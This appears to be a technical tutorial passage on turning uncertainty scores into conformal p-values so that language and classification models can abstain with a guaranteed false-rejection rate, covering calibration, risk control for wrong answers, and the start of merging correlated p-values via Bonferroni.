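# Combining several uncertainty scores into one abstention rule with conformal p-values and multiple testing

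## How does an uncertainty score become a conformal p-value?

A machine-learning model that can abstain either gives its prediction or passes the case to a person or another system. Researchers call this selective prediction. The system decides using one or more uncertainty scores, where a larger score means more reason to abstain. A conformal p-value converts a score into a rank among held-out examples that the system should accept, which lets the developer guarantee a cap on the rate at which the system rejects such examples. The technique belongs to conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that derives error guarantees from ranks and assumes very little about how the data arose. Once the scores are all p-values, they share one scale, so methods from multiple testing (the statistics of drawing conclusions from several tests at once) can combine them into a single decision to answer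 or abstain.

Question answering shows why a system might need more than one score. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained BERT-base, a small language model of that period, on SQuAD, a collection of questions whose answers are phrases in Wikipedia passages. They tested it on an even mixture of SQuAD questions and questions from a source it had not been trained on, such as news stories or trivia with web snippets. The system had to abstain often enough that 80% of the answers it gave were right. Using the probability the model assigned to its best answer, it could answer 48% of the questions. With perfect knowledge of its errors, it could have answered 75%. Much of the shortfall came from the unfamiliar questions, on which the model was overconfident and so abstained too rarely. A second score, measuring how much a question differed from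 the training questions, might have caught some of these cases.

### Density, distance and confidence

Density scores measure how improbable a piece of data looks to a model. A language model gives a probability to each token (a word or a piece of one) in the light of the tokens before it. For a text with tokens $w_1,\dots,w_T$ the usual score is

$$U_{\text{density}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}),$$

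the negative log-likelihood per token. Its exponential is the perplexity. Without the division by $T$ the score would grow with length, as Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, so that a long text would look uncertain merely for being long. The tokens can be those of the question, in which case the score rates the input, or those of the answer given the question.

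Distance scores ask how far the input lies from the training data. The place to measure this is the model's embedding space, where a vector $e(x)$ of $d$ numbers, typically an average of the network's internal activations over the tokens, stands for the input. From the training embeddings the developer estimates a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and computes the Mahalanobis distance

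$$U_{\text{distance}} = \sqrt{(e(x)-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e(x)-\mu)}.$$

If $\Sigma$ were the identity matrix, this would be the ordinary straight-line distance to the mean. The inverse covariance gives less weight to directions in which the training data vary a lot and more to those in which they vary little. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* that half the squared distance equals, up to a constant, the negative log-density of a Gaussian fitted to the embeddings.

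Confidence scores look at the output. If $f(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to candidate answer $y$, the lack of confidence is

$$U_{\text{confidence}} = 1-\max_{y} f(y \mid x).$$

This is the signal that served Kamath and colleagues as their baseline, turned round so that large values favour abstention.

The three formulas produce scores on different scales. Lack of confidence lies between 0 and 1, while the log of the perplexity starts at 0 and has no upper limit. The Mahalanobis distance depends on the size of the embedding. If embeddings follow a Gaussian with known mean and covariance, the squared distance of an ordinary input averages $d$. For BERT-base, which has 768 dimensions, an ordinary distance is therefore about 28, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Only about one ordinary input in fifty would have a distance of 29.2 or more, which is hard to tell from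 the number alone.

Averaging the raw values would also make the decision depend on arbitrary choices of notation, such as whether the distance includes a square root. Ren and colleagues leave it out, and so does *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024). In the Gaussian case, the squared distance varies by about 39 between ordinary inputs, so it would dominate the average with a confidence score that can vary by at most 1. Subtracting each score's mean and dividing by its standard deviation removes the difference in units, but the distributions still have different shapes. A value two standard deviations above the mean is rare for one score and fairly common for another with a long upper tail. Agnimo and colleagues make the same objection to averaging perplexity with Mahalanobis distance. The combined score in their benchmark, HUQ-MD,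 first replaces each value with its percentile among the training examples.

### Ranking against a calibration set

A conformal p-value is also a kind of percentile, with two changes that turn out to matter. The developer sets aside a calibration set: $n$ held-out examples of the kind the system should accept, whose only job is to provide a ranking for new scores. No examples of unfamiliar or dangerous inputs are necessary. With $s_1,\dots,s_n$ for the calibration scores and $s_{\text{new}}$ for the score of the new case, the p-value is

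$$p = \frac{1+\#\{i : s_i \ge s_{\text{new}}\}}{n+1}.$$

If the new question is strange, few calibration questions score as high, so $p$ is small. The system abstains when $p$ is at or below a level the developer fixed beforehand, such as 0.05.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study this construction as a test of the null hypothesis that the new case comes from the same distribution as the calibration set. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SConU*, apply it to language models that answer exam and trivia questions. Their score is the entropy of the model's distribution over possible answers, which is high when the probability is spread across many answers. The system declines to answer when the p-value is low.

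The direction of the inequality in the formula depends on whether small or large scores mark outliers, so it is worth checking before implementation. Bates and colleagues let small scores mark outliers, so they count the calibration scores at or below the new one. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, let large scores mark outliers, but their printed formula also counts the scores at or below the new one. Code that followed it literally would give the most extreme outliers the largest p-values.

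The formula uses only the order of the scores, so any strictly increasing transformation leaves $p$ unchanged. Perplexity and its logarithm give the same p-value, as do the Mahalanobis distance and its square, although switching between them would change a raw average of scores. A p-value of 0.02 also has the same meaning whichever score produced it. Novello and colleagues count this among the main attractions of p-values for out-of-distribution detection (recognising inputs unlike the training data).

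### Why the p-value is valid

A p-value is valid if, whenever the null hypothesis is true,

$$\mathbb{P}(p \le t) \le t \quad \text{for every } t \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

A system that abstains when $p \le 0.05$ then rejects at most 5% of the cases it should accept, on average over possible calibration sets.

The proof rests on one assumption, exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence as exchangeable if its joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool. For example, if a developer picks 1,000 different questions at random from a log, uses 999 for calibration and treats the last as new, the 1,000 questions are exchangeable although they are not independent. If the same fixed function then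 scores every question, the scores are exchangeable too.

1. Since $s_{\text{new}} \ge s_{\text{new}}$, the added one in the numerator is simply the new score counting itself. Hence $p = R/(n+1)$, where $R$ is the number of scores, among all $n+1$, that are at least as large as the new one. The largest score has $R=1$, the second largest $R=2$, and so on.
2. Fix the collection of $n+1$ values without regard to which case produced which, and suppose for now that all of them differ. Under exchangeability, every way of assigning the values to the cases is equally likely. The new case therefore holds each value with probability $1/(n+1)$, and $R$ is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to $n+1$.
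3. The event $p \le t$ is the event $R \le t(n+1)$. The number of ranks that satisfy it is $t(n+1)$ rounded down, so
$$\mathbb{P}(p \le t) = \frac{\lfloor t(n+1)\rfloor}{n+1} \le t.$$
4. Step 3 holds for every collection of values, so it also holds after averaging over the collections that could have arisen.

With $n=999$ and $t=0.05$, the true rate equals the 5% bound because 50 of the 1,000 ranks qualify. With $n=50$, only 2 of the 51 ranks qualify, so the true rate is 3.9%. The bound does not depend on the shape of the score's distribution, the size of the model or the quality of the score.

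Ties are common in practice. One simple score in the benchmark of Agnimo and colleagues, for example, counts the different meanings among ten sampled answers, so it can take only ten values. When scores tie, $R$ is no longer uniform, but a counting argument in *Full Conformal Prediction under Stochastic Non-Conformity Measure* (2026) still applies. Each of the $n+1$ cases gets its own p-value by being ranked against all of them. Among the cases with a p-value of at most $k/(n+1)$, the one with the lowest score has at most $k$ cases scoring at least as high, including itself. Every case in this group is among those $k$, so the group has at most $k$ members. By exchangeability, the new case is no more likely than any other to be in the group, so its chance of being there is at most $k/(n+1)$.

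So ties can only make the test more cautious, which reduces its detection power. If the new question shares the highest value with 30 of 999 calibration questions, its p-value is 0.031, and with that calibration set no question can reach 0.02 unless it exceeds every calibration score. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) describes adding a tiny random number to each score, which breaks ties at random and makes the ranks uniform again. However, the system may then answer a question one time and decline the same question the next.

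### The added one and the smallest p-value

The ones added to the numerator and denominator keep the p-value valid. Without them, it would be the plain fraction of calibration scores at or above the new score, which is zero whenever the new score is higher than all of them. This happens to an ordinary question with probability $1/(n+1)$, but a valid p-value must have zero probability of equaling zero under the null hypothesis. The excess in abstentions is proportionally greatest at strict thresholds. With 999 calibration questions and a threshold of 0.0001, the plain fraction leads to abstention on one ordinary question in 1,000, ten times the intended rate. Small calibration sets also give too high a rate at looser thresholds. With 20 examples and a threshold of 0.05, the rate is 2 in 21, or 9.5%.

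The same issue arises in permutation tests, which compare a statistic with its values after random reshuffling of the data. Angelopoulos and colleagues credit Phipson and Smyth's *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) with showing that the uncorrected version can badly exceed its nominal error rate. *permApprox* (2026) gives another reason to avoid zeros, which applies directly to merging. Corrections for multiple testing commonly multiply p-values by a factor, which leaves a zero unchanged, so one faulty score could force an abstention however many other scores looked normal.

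With the correction, the smallest possible p-value from $n$ calibration questions is $1/(n+1)$, and all p-values are multiples of it. With 999 calibration questions, the p-value cannot fall below 0.001, however unusual the input. With 18, the minimum is 1/19, about 0.053, so a system with a threshold of 0.05 would never abstain. *permApprox* avoids the analogous limit for permutation tests by fitting a parametric curve to the tail and extrapolating beyond the observed values. Doing this for abstention would replace a guarantee that holds for any score distribution with one that depends on the curve being correct.

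### Why the calibration set must be separate

Step 2 of the proof treats the new case and the calibration cases alike, which is not valid if the calibration examples were also used to build the score. For example, suppose the score is the distance from the input to its nearest neighbour in a reference set. If the calibration questions belong to that set, each is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero. Any new question is at a positive distance, so it receives the smallest possible p-value and goes unanswered.

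The Mahalanobis distance has the same problem, though it is harder to see. Suppose a developer estimates $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from 2,000 questions with Gaussian embeddings of 768 dimensions, then ranks new questions against those same 2,000. The algebra of the sample covariance makes the average squared distance of the 2,000 almost exactly 768. For a new question of the same kind, the expected value is about 1,249, because the estimated covariance also fits chance patterns that are specific to the 2,000. Almost every ordinary new question would therefore have a larger distance than all the calibration questions. The percentiles in HUQ-MD have this weakness, since the training examples used for the ranking were also used to estimate the mean and covariance. This does no harm when the score is only used to order answers from more to less certain, but it means the percentile can't be read as an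 error rate.

A network tends to be more confident on questions it saw in training than on equally easy new ones, so its confidence on training questions is a poor reference for its confidence on new ones. Manual choices can cause a similar problem. A developer who tries several network layers and keeps the one that looks best on the calibration questions has fitted the score to those questions.

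Bates and colleagues avoid all this by splitting the clean data. They train the score on one part and use the other, which can be a different size, to rank it. The developer can then use any score. Laghuvarapu, Jin and Sun (2026), who apply related p-values to computer-designed drug molecules in *CONFHIT*, explain that error control holds for any score trained independently of the calibration and test data, while the quality of the score determines the power.

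### A worked example

A system that answers questions about encyclopedia articles might have a calibration set of 999 such questions. Someone asks it about a clause in a tenancy agreement. The system computes its three uncertainty scores for this question and, for each score, counts the calibration questions with a larger value. No values are tied.

| Score | Calibration questions with a larger score | Conformal p-value |
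|---|---|---|
| Distance (Mahalanobis) | 19 | (1 + 19) / 1,000 = 0.02 |
| Lack of confidence | 59 | (1 + 59) / 1,000 = 0.06 |
| Density (perplexity) | 299 | (1 + 299) / 1,000 = 0.30 |

The question's embedding is unusually far from the training data, the model's confidence is lower than usual, and the wording is ordinary. At a threshold of 0.05, the distance score alone would lead the system to abstain, while either of the other scores alone would let it answer. Each p-value is valid on its own, but picking the smallest after seeing all three generally does not give a valid p-value, because it falls below 0.05 whenever any of the three does.

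### What the number means

A p-value of 0.02 means that an ordinary question, of the kind used for calibration, gets a score this extreme at most 2% of the time. It does not mean that the question has a 2% chance of being ordinary, or that the answer has a 98% chance of being wrong. The chance that a question is ordinary, given its score, also depends on what share of incoming questions are unfamiliar. Suppose the distance score gives a p-value of 0.02 or less to half of all unfamiliar questions and to 2% of ordinary ones. If one question in ten is unfamiliar, about 26% of the questions with such p-values are ordinary. If one in a hundred is unfamiliar, about 80% are.

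The p-value does not directly test whether an answer is wrong, because the null hypothesis concerns only the kind of question. In the experiments of Kamath and colleagues, a perfect abstainer could have answered 75% of the mixed test questions at 80% accuracy, which implies that the model answered about 60% of all the questions correctly. Even if it made no mistakes on the familiar half, it must have answered around a fifth of the unfamiliar half correctly. A system that abstained on every unfamiliar question would have withheld those correct answers. A model can also be wrong about a question that looks ordinary on every score. Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 uncertainty scores with the occurrence of hallucination in three open-weight language models and found an association that varied widely and was often weak. They counted a statement as a hallucination if it was unsupported by the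 given text or by what the model should know. Ranking such a score against a calibration set cannot add information that the score lacks.

For the same reason, a large p-value does not show that an input is safe. A random number generator used as an uncertainty score would produce valid p-values but detect nothing. Real scores can do worse than random on particular inputs. Ren and colleagues trained a summarisation model on BBC articles and tested whether various scores could distinguish CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC ones. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar article gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance level. The perplexity of the summary had an AUROC of 0.424, which means the unfamiliar articles tended to look more normal than the familiar ones, even though the model sometimes summarised a CNN story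 as "All images are copyrighted".

With a large calibration set, the average p-value of the unfamiliar inputs is close to one minus the AUROC. For perplexity, this average is about 0.58 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, above the 0.5 that BBC articles would average. For the Mahalanobis distance of the summary's embedding, which has an AUROC of 0.944, it is about 0.06. In the tenancy example, the p-value of 0.30 from perplexity is therefore weak evidence that the question is familiar, and it does little to offset the 0.02 from the distance.

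## What does a controlled false-rejection rate promise?

A valid p-value limits how often the system abstains on cases like those in the calibration set, so the developer decides what the guarantee covers by choosing the calibration examples. If the set includes all kinds of in-domain questions, even those the model gets wrong, the guarantee limits abstention on familiar questions, whereas a set of only correctly answered questions limits abstention on questions the model can answer.

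The difference matters most when the model makes many mistakes on familiar questions. Suppose it gets 30% of them wrong, and the developer calibrates on all familiar questions at a level of 5%. Out of 1,000 familiar questions, the system then abstains on about 50 at most. Even if all 50 abstentions fell on wrong answers, this limit would force the system to give 250 of its 300 wrong answers, so 26% of the 950 answers it gives would be wrong. In general, if a share $\mu$ of the model's answers is wrong and the system abstains on a share $a$ of questions, the error rate among the answers it gives is at least $(\mu-a)/(1-a)$.

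Calibrating on correctly answered questions removes this obstacle, because declining a question the model would get wrong no longer counts as a false rejection. The system may decline all 300. But someone has to check the model's answers to the calibration questions, and the guarantee depends on how accurate those checks are.

### Hypotheses about the model's output

Researchers who work on out-of-distribution detection usually test whether a new input comes from the training distribution of inputs, $P_X$. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object that this hypothesis does not involve the model at all, although the purpose is to flag untrustworthy outputs of a particular model. With $\hat Y$ for the model's output, they propose

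$$H_0: (X_{\text{test}}, Y_{\text{test}}) \sim P_{X,\hat Y},$$

where $Y_{\text{test}}$ is the true label of the new input and $P_{X,\hat Y}$ is the joint distribution of inputs and model outputs. The hypothesis can fail because the input is unfamiliar or because the model has the wrong idea of how inputs relate to labels. For example, if a classifier labels every husky as a wolf, an ordinary photograph of a husky is a familiar input, but its true label does not fit the model's outputs.

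The true label is unknown when the system has to decide, so Magesh and colleagues suggest using the model's prediction instead. This removes most of what the definition added. The prediction is computed from the input, so the pair of input and prediction follows $P_{X,\hat Y}$ for any familiar input, including the husky. Magesh and colleagues draw the related conclusion that a useful test needs more from the model than its final output, such as intermediate features or gradients. They compute p-values by ranking the new input against a whole hold-out set of in-distribution samples, including any the model misclassified. Their guarantee therefore limits the abstention rate on familiar inputs, while the richer definition motivates the choice of scores.

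Two of the same researchers added the filter in a later paper, *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025). Its null hypothesis is that a prompt is unlikely to generate a hallucination. To build the calibration set, Li et al. sample 20 answers to each prompt and compare them with a reference answer using ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. An answer passes if its ROUGE-L score is at least 0.3, and a prompt enters the calibration set if at least 18 of its 20 answers pass. The false-rejection rate is then the probability of flagging a prompt that meets this 18-of-20 standard, and the detection power is the probability of flagging one that doesn't.

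This null hypothesis is about the prompt, not the one answer the user sees, so a prompt can satisfy it and still produce a wrong answer one time in ten. The label is also noisy near the cut-off. If a model's answers to a question each pass with 85% probability, independently of each other, the question has about a 40% chance of getting at least 18 passes out of 20. Word overlap adds more errors, since a wrong answer can share many words with the right one. Every method that needs to know which answers were correct depends on labels in this way. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) focuses on this dependence in systems that turn questions into database queries, where, in the words of its subtitle, the labels "set the reported risk".

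### Some training class or the predicted class

Image classifiers allow a finer choice because the developer can calibrate each class separately. In *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection*, Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021) compute a p-value $q^c$ for each class $c$ by ranking the new image against held-out images of that class. They then consider two null hypotheses.

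One null hypothesis is that the image comes from some training class. The system rejects this hypothesis only if the largest of the p-values $q^1,\dots,q^k$ is at most $\alpha$. This is valid because the largest p-value is never smaller than the p-value for the true class, which falls to $\alpha$ or below with probability at most $\alpha$. However, the test has lower power because it misses an unfamiliar image that looks normal for even one class.

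The other hypothesis is that the image comes from the class the network predicted, $\hat y$. Here the system looks only at $q^{\hat y}$. Haroush and colleagues bound the probability of rejecting a familiar image by

$$\alpha\,P(\hat y = y) + P(\hat y \neq y),$$

where $y$ is the true class. Misclassification enters because the network picks the comparison group. If it takes a cat for a dog, the system ranks the cat against dogs. The cat may look like an extreme dog, and the calibration images of dogs give no limit on how often this happens. The bound therefore assumes the worst, that the system rejects every misclassified image. With 95% accuracy and $\alpha = 0.05$, it comes to 9.75%. To bring it down to 5%, the developer would have to lower the threshold to $(0.05-e)/(1-e)$, where $e$ is the network's error rate, and this is impossible once $e$ reaches 5%.

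Rejecting the misclassified cat is a mistake only if the aim is to accept all familiar images. The hypothesis, read literally, is false for that image because the image does not come from the predicted class. Haroush and colleagues note that rejection indicates that an image is either misclassified or out of distribution, and a system meant to avoid errors should decline both.

Their proof has a small gap. It assumes that among correctly classified images, $q^y$ is at most $\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$. But the calibration images for each class include misclassified ones, so the p-value is valid for the class as a whole but not necessarily for its correctly classified images. Suppose $\alpha = 0.05$, the network misclassifies 10% of images, and the system rejects all of these. If the highest-scoring 5% of each class are all correctly classified, the system rejects them too, and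 the total rejection rate is 15%, while the bound gives 14.5%. The sum of the two probabilities, $\alpha + P(\hat y \neq y)$, is a bound that always holds. The original bound also holds if the developer calibrates each class only on its correctly classified images.

A different calibration set removes the error term. The developer can rank an image predicted to be a dog against all held-out images that the network called dogs, including misclassified cats. Since the prediction depends only on the image, a familiar image called a dog is exchangeable with those calibration images, and the false-rejection rate is at most $\alpha$. The system is then less likely to reject misclassified cats, because the calibration set contains similar cats.

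### Five percent false rejections and many wrong answers

Whichever null hypothesis the developer picks, the false-rejection rate is not the share of wrong answers among the answers users receive, which is what most users care about. Suppose a model would answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. The developer calibrates on correctly answered questions, the false-rejection rate is exactly 5%, and the score detects 40% of the wrong answers.

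| | Model would be right | Model would be wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| System abstains | 35 | 120 | 155 |
| System answers | 665 | 180 | 845 |

The guarantee holds, and 180 of the 845 answers are wrong, or 21%. Without abstention, the error rate would have been 30%.

With $F$ for the false-rejection rate, $D$ for the detection power and $\mu$ for the share of questions the model would get wrong, the error rate among answers is

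$$\frac{\mu(1-D)}{\mu(1-D)+(1-\mu)(1-F)}.$$

The calibration set of correct answers determines only $F$. An uninformative score would detect 5% of the wrong answers and leave the error rate at 30%. To reduce the error rate to 5% in this example, the system would need to detect about 88% of them. The error rate also depends on the questions people ask. With the same $F$ and $D$, it is 7% if the model would get a tenth of the questions wrong and 39% if it would get half of them wrong. The developer can't learn which of these situations applies from a set of correct answers, however large.

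### Conformal abstention and its correctness bound

To bound errors among answers, the developer needs labelled calibration questions of both kinds. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses such a set to give guarantees on how often the model answers and how often its answers are correct.

The participation guarantee comes from the ranks of the uncertainty scores. Let $k$ be $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ rounded up, and let $\tau$ be the $k$-th smallest of the $n$ calibration scores. The system answers if the new score is at most $\tau$, which is the same as abstaining when the conformal p-value, computed from all calibration questions, is at most $\alpha$. If no scores are tied, it follows that

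$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{answer}) = \frac{k}{n+1} \;<\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The lower limit is another way of saying that the p-value is valid. The upper limit is useful for the correctness bound, which Xu and colleagues derive in three steps.

1. Suppose the model answered $c$ calibration questions correctly, and $m$ of these have scores of at most $\tau$. If the new answer is correct, its score is exchangeable with the $c$ scores of correct answers. This leads to the bound $P(\text{answer} \mid \text{correct}) \ge 1-\beta$, where their definition of $\beta$ amounts to $1-\beta = m/(c+1)$.
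2. They set the probability that the new answer is correct equal to the calibration fraction, $P(\text{correct}) = c/n$.
3. Bayes' rule combines these with the upper limit on participation:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{answer}) \;\ge\; \frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha+1/(n+1)}\cdot\frac{c}{n}.$$

Step 2 does not follow from exchangeability. Exchangeability implies that every answer, in the calibration set or new, has the same probability of being correct, so $c/n$ equals that probability on average over calibration sets but can be higher or lower in any one set. Step 1 has a similar problem, since the usual conformal argument requires a level fixed in advance and $\beta$ comes from the same data.

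For example, suppose a model is right 90% of the time and its uncertainty score is pure noise, so its accuracy is the same at any threshold. The developer has 20 calibration questions and sets $\alpha = 0.05$, which makes $\tau$ the largest calibration score. If all 20 calibration answers are right, the formula gives a lower bound of 95.5%, and if 19 are right, it gives 90.5%. Both bounds exceed the true accuracy, and 39% of calibration sets produce one or the other. Averaged over all calibration sets, the bound is about 85%, which is below the true accuracy.

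More data shrink the error but also the margin that is meant to absorb it. When $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ is a whole number, the bound simplifies to

$$\frac{m}{k+1}\cdot\frac{c\,(n+1)}{(c+1)\,n},$$

where the second factor is at most 1 and usually very close to it. The observed accuracy of the accepted calibration answers is $m/k$, so the bound is nearly the same number. With 999 calibration questions, $\alpha = 0.2$, 600 correct answers and 560 of them accepted, the observed accuracy is 70.0% and the bound is 69.9%. The standard error of an accuracy measured on 800 answers is about 1.6 percentage points, so the true accuracy could easily be below the bound. A 95% lower confidence limit would be about 67%.

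Xu and colleagues report that accuracy exceeded the bound across a wide range of thresholds on simple questions about Wikidata. This is consistent with the analysis here, since the formula is close to the truth on average. The bound works as an estimate of accuracy, but it is not a finite-sample guarantee for the calibration set in use.

### Risk control for wrong answers

Other methods keep the risk of wrong answers below a target $\varepsilon$. The simplest version bounds the joint probability that the system answers and is wrong. In the table of 1,000 questions, the system answers 180 wrongly, so the joint probability is 18%, while 21% of the answers given are wrong. The joint probability can be low just because the system rarely answers. If it answers one question in ten and gets a fifth of those wrong, the joint probability is only 2%. Xu and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier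 conformal abstention method by Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues (2024), which bounds the joint probability.

The joint probability has a technical advantage: a stricter threshold can only reduce it. This is what conformal risk control requires, a generalisation of conformal prediction to losses other than missing the true label. As Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, sets out the method, the developer takes the loosest threshold for which

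$$\frac{1+\#\{\text{accepted wrong calibration answers}\}}{n+1} \le \varepsilon.$$

The added one again stands for the new case, which might be wrong. With 999 calibration questions and a target of 5%, the threshold may admit at most 49 wrong answers. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), a system that translates English instructions into temporal logic, calibrates its acceptance threshold this way to keep joint risk within a budget.

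The error rate among answers can move in either direction as the threshold loosens, because an extra correct answer lowers it and an extra wrong one raises it. Researchers therefore rewrite the target as a limit on an expected loss. Each wrong answer has a loss of $1-\varepsilon$, each correct answer $-\varepsilon$ and each abstention 0, and the error rate is at most $\varepsilon$ exactly when the expected loss is zero or less. *LEC* (2025) adds up these losses on the calibration set and picks the loosest threshold at which the total is $-1$ or lower.

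The total fluctuates as the threshold loosens, so a search for the loosest acceptable threshold tends to pick one where the total is low by chance. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, constructed a distribution for which this happens. With 25 calibration examples and a target of 20%, they calculated the LEC rule's exact error rate as 20.8%, which is only slightly above the target but enough to disprove the guarantee.

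Angelopoulos relates the possible excess to how far the threshold moves when one example is removed from the data, and derives a bound with a slack term $\beta$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ of Xu and colleagues). Wang and colleagues note that a slack of $\beta$ in the expected loss allows the error rate among answers to reach $\varepsilon + \beta/r$, where $r$ is the share of questions answered. A slack of one percentage point becomes five if the system answers a fifth of the questions. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) instead limits the search to a fixed grid of thresholds. The excess risk then grows only logarithmically with the size of the grid and shrinks with more calibration data. A matching lower bound shows that this excess cannot be eliminated without further assumptions.

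Wang and colleagues' method starts from a threshold found safe on separate labelled data and searches only a limited number of ranks beyond it. They compared SC-D, the better of the method's two versions, with LEC at a 20% target, using open-weight Qwen2.5 models.

| Questions and model | LEC: answered / wrong among answers | SC-D: answered / wrong among answers |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, 32B | 99.96% / 16.0% | 77.5% / 7.8% |
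| TriviaQA, 32B | 63.8% / 20.2% | 39.0% / 10.4% |
| TriviaQA, 7B | 34.7% / 19.9% | 0.4% / 12.2% |

SC-D also used labels from 60% of the data, compared with 25% for LEC. Its proven guarantee came with considerably fewer answers, while LEC stayed close to the target on real questions despite the counterexample. On CommonsenseQA with the 32B model, the answers SC-D added beyond its safe starting point had an error rate of 23%, above the target. The method allows this because it controls the average error rate, and the starting point's low error rate offsets the higher rate among the added answers.

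### Confidence for the calibration set in use

SC-D's guarantee averages over the final calibration sets, but a developer with one calibration set might prefer a guarantee for that set. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, obtain one from confidence intervals. They fix a grid of $K$ thresholds in advance. At each threshold, they count the accepted calibration answers and the wrong ones among them, then compute an upper confidence limit on the error rate that fails with probability at most $\delta/K$. All $K$ limits therefore hold with probability at least $1-\delta$, so the developer can safely choose the loosest threshold whose limit is below the target. They call the error rate among accepted answers a false discovery rate, a term that in outlier detection refers to wrongly rejected cases.

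Dong and Shinnou's printed algorithm departs from this proof. It uses $\delta$ in place of $\delta/K$, tries every observed score as a threshold, and keeps the loosest one that passes. They justify the change by fixed-sequence testing, in which the developer tests thresholds in a preset order without dividing $\delta$. But fixed-sequence testing has to stop at the first failure, and their algorithm does not. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) applies the method correctly, moving from strict to loose thresholds on a fixed grid and stopping at the first failure. Fixed-sequence testing need not be overly conservative. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, two versions of Learn then Test, the framework behind such procedures, answered more questions than SC-D in 51 of 60 cases.

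Dong and Shinnou's average error rates are mostly below the target. On CommonsenseQA with a target of 10%, Qwen2.5-7B answered 77% of questions with an average error rate of 9.2%, compared with 21.2% when it answered everything. But with a target of 5%, the algorithm found a threshold for Vicuna-13B in only 14 of 100 random splits, and the average error rate in those was 5.5%. Even a correct version could have this problem, because the theorem bounds the probability that the method finds a threshold and the threshold is bad, not the error rate among the cases where it finds one. When few calibration sets yield a threshold, those that do are more likely to have done so by luck.

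*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) offers an even weaker guarantee, which holds only in the limit of large calibration sets, in return for a simpler procedure. Any of these error rates can also hide differences between groups, as *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) stresses. For example, if 5% of 800 answers to easy questions are wrong and 30% of 200 answers to hard questions are wrong, the overall error rate is 10%.

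### How much abstention a low error rate requires

A target for errors among answers also implies a minimum amount of abstention. Kotte derives it by assuming the best case, in which every declined answer would have been wrong. If the model's error rate on all questions is $\mu$, the system must abstain on a share of at least

$$\frac{\mu-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

to keep the error rate among answers to $\varepsilon$. No score or calibration method can do better. Kotte measured $\mu$ for five open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, they got 44% of answers wrong on average, so a 10% target requires abstaining on at least 38% of questions. On NQ Open, a set of real search queries, they got 80% wrong, and the minimum is 78%. For extracting data into JSON, they got 3% wrong, and no abstention is necessary.

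These figures conflict with a 5% false-rejection rate if the calibration set includes familiar questions whether or not the model answers them correctly. A system that abstains on at most 5% of such questions can keep errors to 10% of its answers only if the model's error rate is at most 14.5%. If the calibration set contains only correctly answered questions, the two targets are compatible at any error rate, provided the score is good enough. At the TriviaQA error rate of 44%, a system that keeps 95% of the correct answers would have to reject about 87% of the wrong ones to meet the 10% target.

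## How can p-values from correlated scores be merged?

For the question about a tenancy agreement, the system has three valid p-values: 0.02 from distance, 0.06 from lack of confidence and 0.30 from density. All three test the same null hypothesis, but the system must make one decision. A merging rule is a function $F$ that combines the p-values $p_1,\dots,p_K$ into one number. The rule is valid if this number is also a valid p-value, so abstaining when $F\le\alpha$ gives a false-rejection rate of at most $\alpha$.

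The p-values are hard to merge because they depend on each other. All the scores come from the same question and usually from the same model, so they tend to be correlated even among ordinary questions. For example, a rare technical term can raise the perplexity and lower the model's confidence. The validity of each p-value limits how often it is small, but does not determine how often several are small together.

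Some merging rules are valid under any dependence between the p-values, and others need an assumption about the dependence. Vovk, Wang and Wang (2021) point out in *Admissible ways of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* that if a rule assumes independence, a small merged value may be evidence against independence rather than against the null hypothesis. In that case, the system would decline an ordinary question because two of its scores measure nearly the same thing.

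### Bonferroni and other rules based on ordered p-values

The Bonferroni rule multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of p-values:

$$F_{\text{Bonf}} = K\min(p_1,\dots,p_K).$$

The proof takes one line. The merged value is at most $\alpha$ exactly when at least one $p_k$ is at most $\alpha/K$, and the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities:

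$$\mathbb{P}(F_{\text{Bonf}}\le\alpha)\le\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{P}\left(p_k\le\frac{\alpha}{K}\right)\le K\cdot\frac{\alpha}{K}=\alpha.$$

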